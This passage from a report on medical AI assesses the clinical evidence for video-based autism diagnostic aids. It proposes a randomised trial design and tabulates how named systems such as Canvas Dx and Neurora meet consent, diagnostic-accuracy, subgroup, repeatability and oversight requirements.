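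Weak clinical evidence may also be a warning about safety. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that, among 903 AI devices, those with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. This does not prove that better testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that report more may also design their products more carefully.

A trial of an autism diagnostic aid could randomly assign some clinics to use it and others to continue as usual. Researchers would follow every referred child, including those with negative or indeterminate results. They could measure how long children waited for a correct diagnosis and for support, how many received a mistaken diagnosis, and how the children were communicating and coping two years later. Canvas Dx would be a good candidate because children received a diagnosis quickly in Sohl and colleagues' study.

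Trials of movement counters would need to measure different outcomes, such as whether pupils felt less distressed, because a fall in stimming is not a benefit in itself.

### Requirements for a video system

The table combines legal requirements with research guidelines and sets a higher standard than any regulator currently does. A tool that only counts movements, with no claims about autism, would need verified movement labels instead of verified diagnoses, but most of the other requirements would still apply.

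| What to show | Rule or guideline | Systems that meet or miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful consent for recordings | GDPR and US research rules, where they apply | Neurora's researchers obtained parents' written consent. Detectors trained on the SSBD use YouTube videos whose families nobody asked. |
| Verified diagnoses | FDA special controls; STARD-AI | Specialists diagnosed the children in the main Canvas Dx study. Classifiers trained on the Kaggle photographs had no confirmed diagnoses. |
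| Different children in training and test data | STARD-AI; PROBAST+AI | Honarmand and colleagues kept children separate. Jabbar and colleagues do not report doing so. |
| Consecutive referred patients | STARD-AI asks how researchers recruited; the FDA requires testing under expected conditions of use | Canvas Dx was tested on children whose development had caused concern. Neurora's researchers recruited diagnostic groups separately. |
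| Comparison with other conditions | STARD-AI asks which other conditions the non-autistic children had | The Canvas Dx study included 263 non-autistic children with other conditions. Honarmand and colleagues' test included none. |
| Precise results for each subgroup | TRIPOD+AI; the AI Act's rule on representative data | SenseToKnow's researchers reported results by race, but with only 28 neurotypical Black toddlers. ASDMotion's test had six girls. |
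| The same result when repeated | FDA advice on devices that measure symptoms | Li and colleagues' system changed its label for 18.6% of videos. Argus Cognitive planned a test of repeatability, according to NIH's *ARGUS-MDS* (2021), but Kamal and colleagues report no repeat assessments. |
| An indeterminate option | No rule requires one; STARD-AI asks how researchers handled such results | Canvas Dx and EarliPoint have one. The version of Neurora in the published study classified every child with usable recordings. |
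| Review by a clinician | FDA rule against stand-alone use; the AI Act's rule on human oversight | Canvas Dx is available only on prescription. A parent can question a chatbot with no clinician involved. |
| Monitoring after release | US rules on reporting harm; EU and UK device law | Researchers have published results for 254 children who used Canvas Dx after its release. Nobody has to monitor research code that a clinician downloads. |
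| Benefit to children | No FDA special control requires it; CONSORT-AI covers how to report a trial | None of the systems described here has shown this in a randomised trial. |
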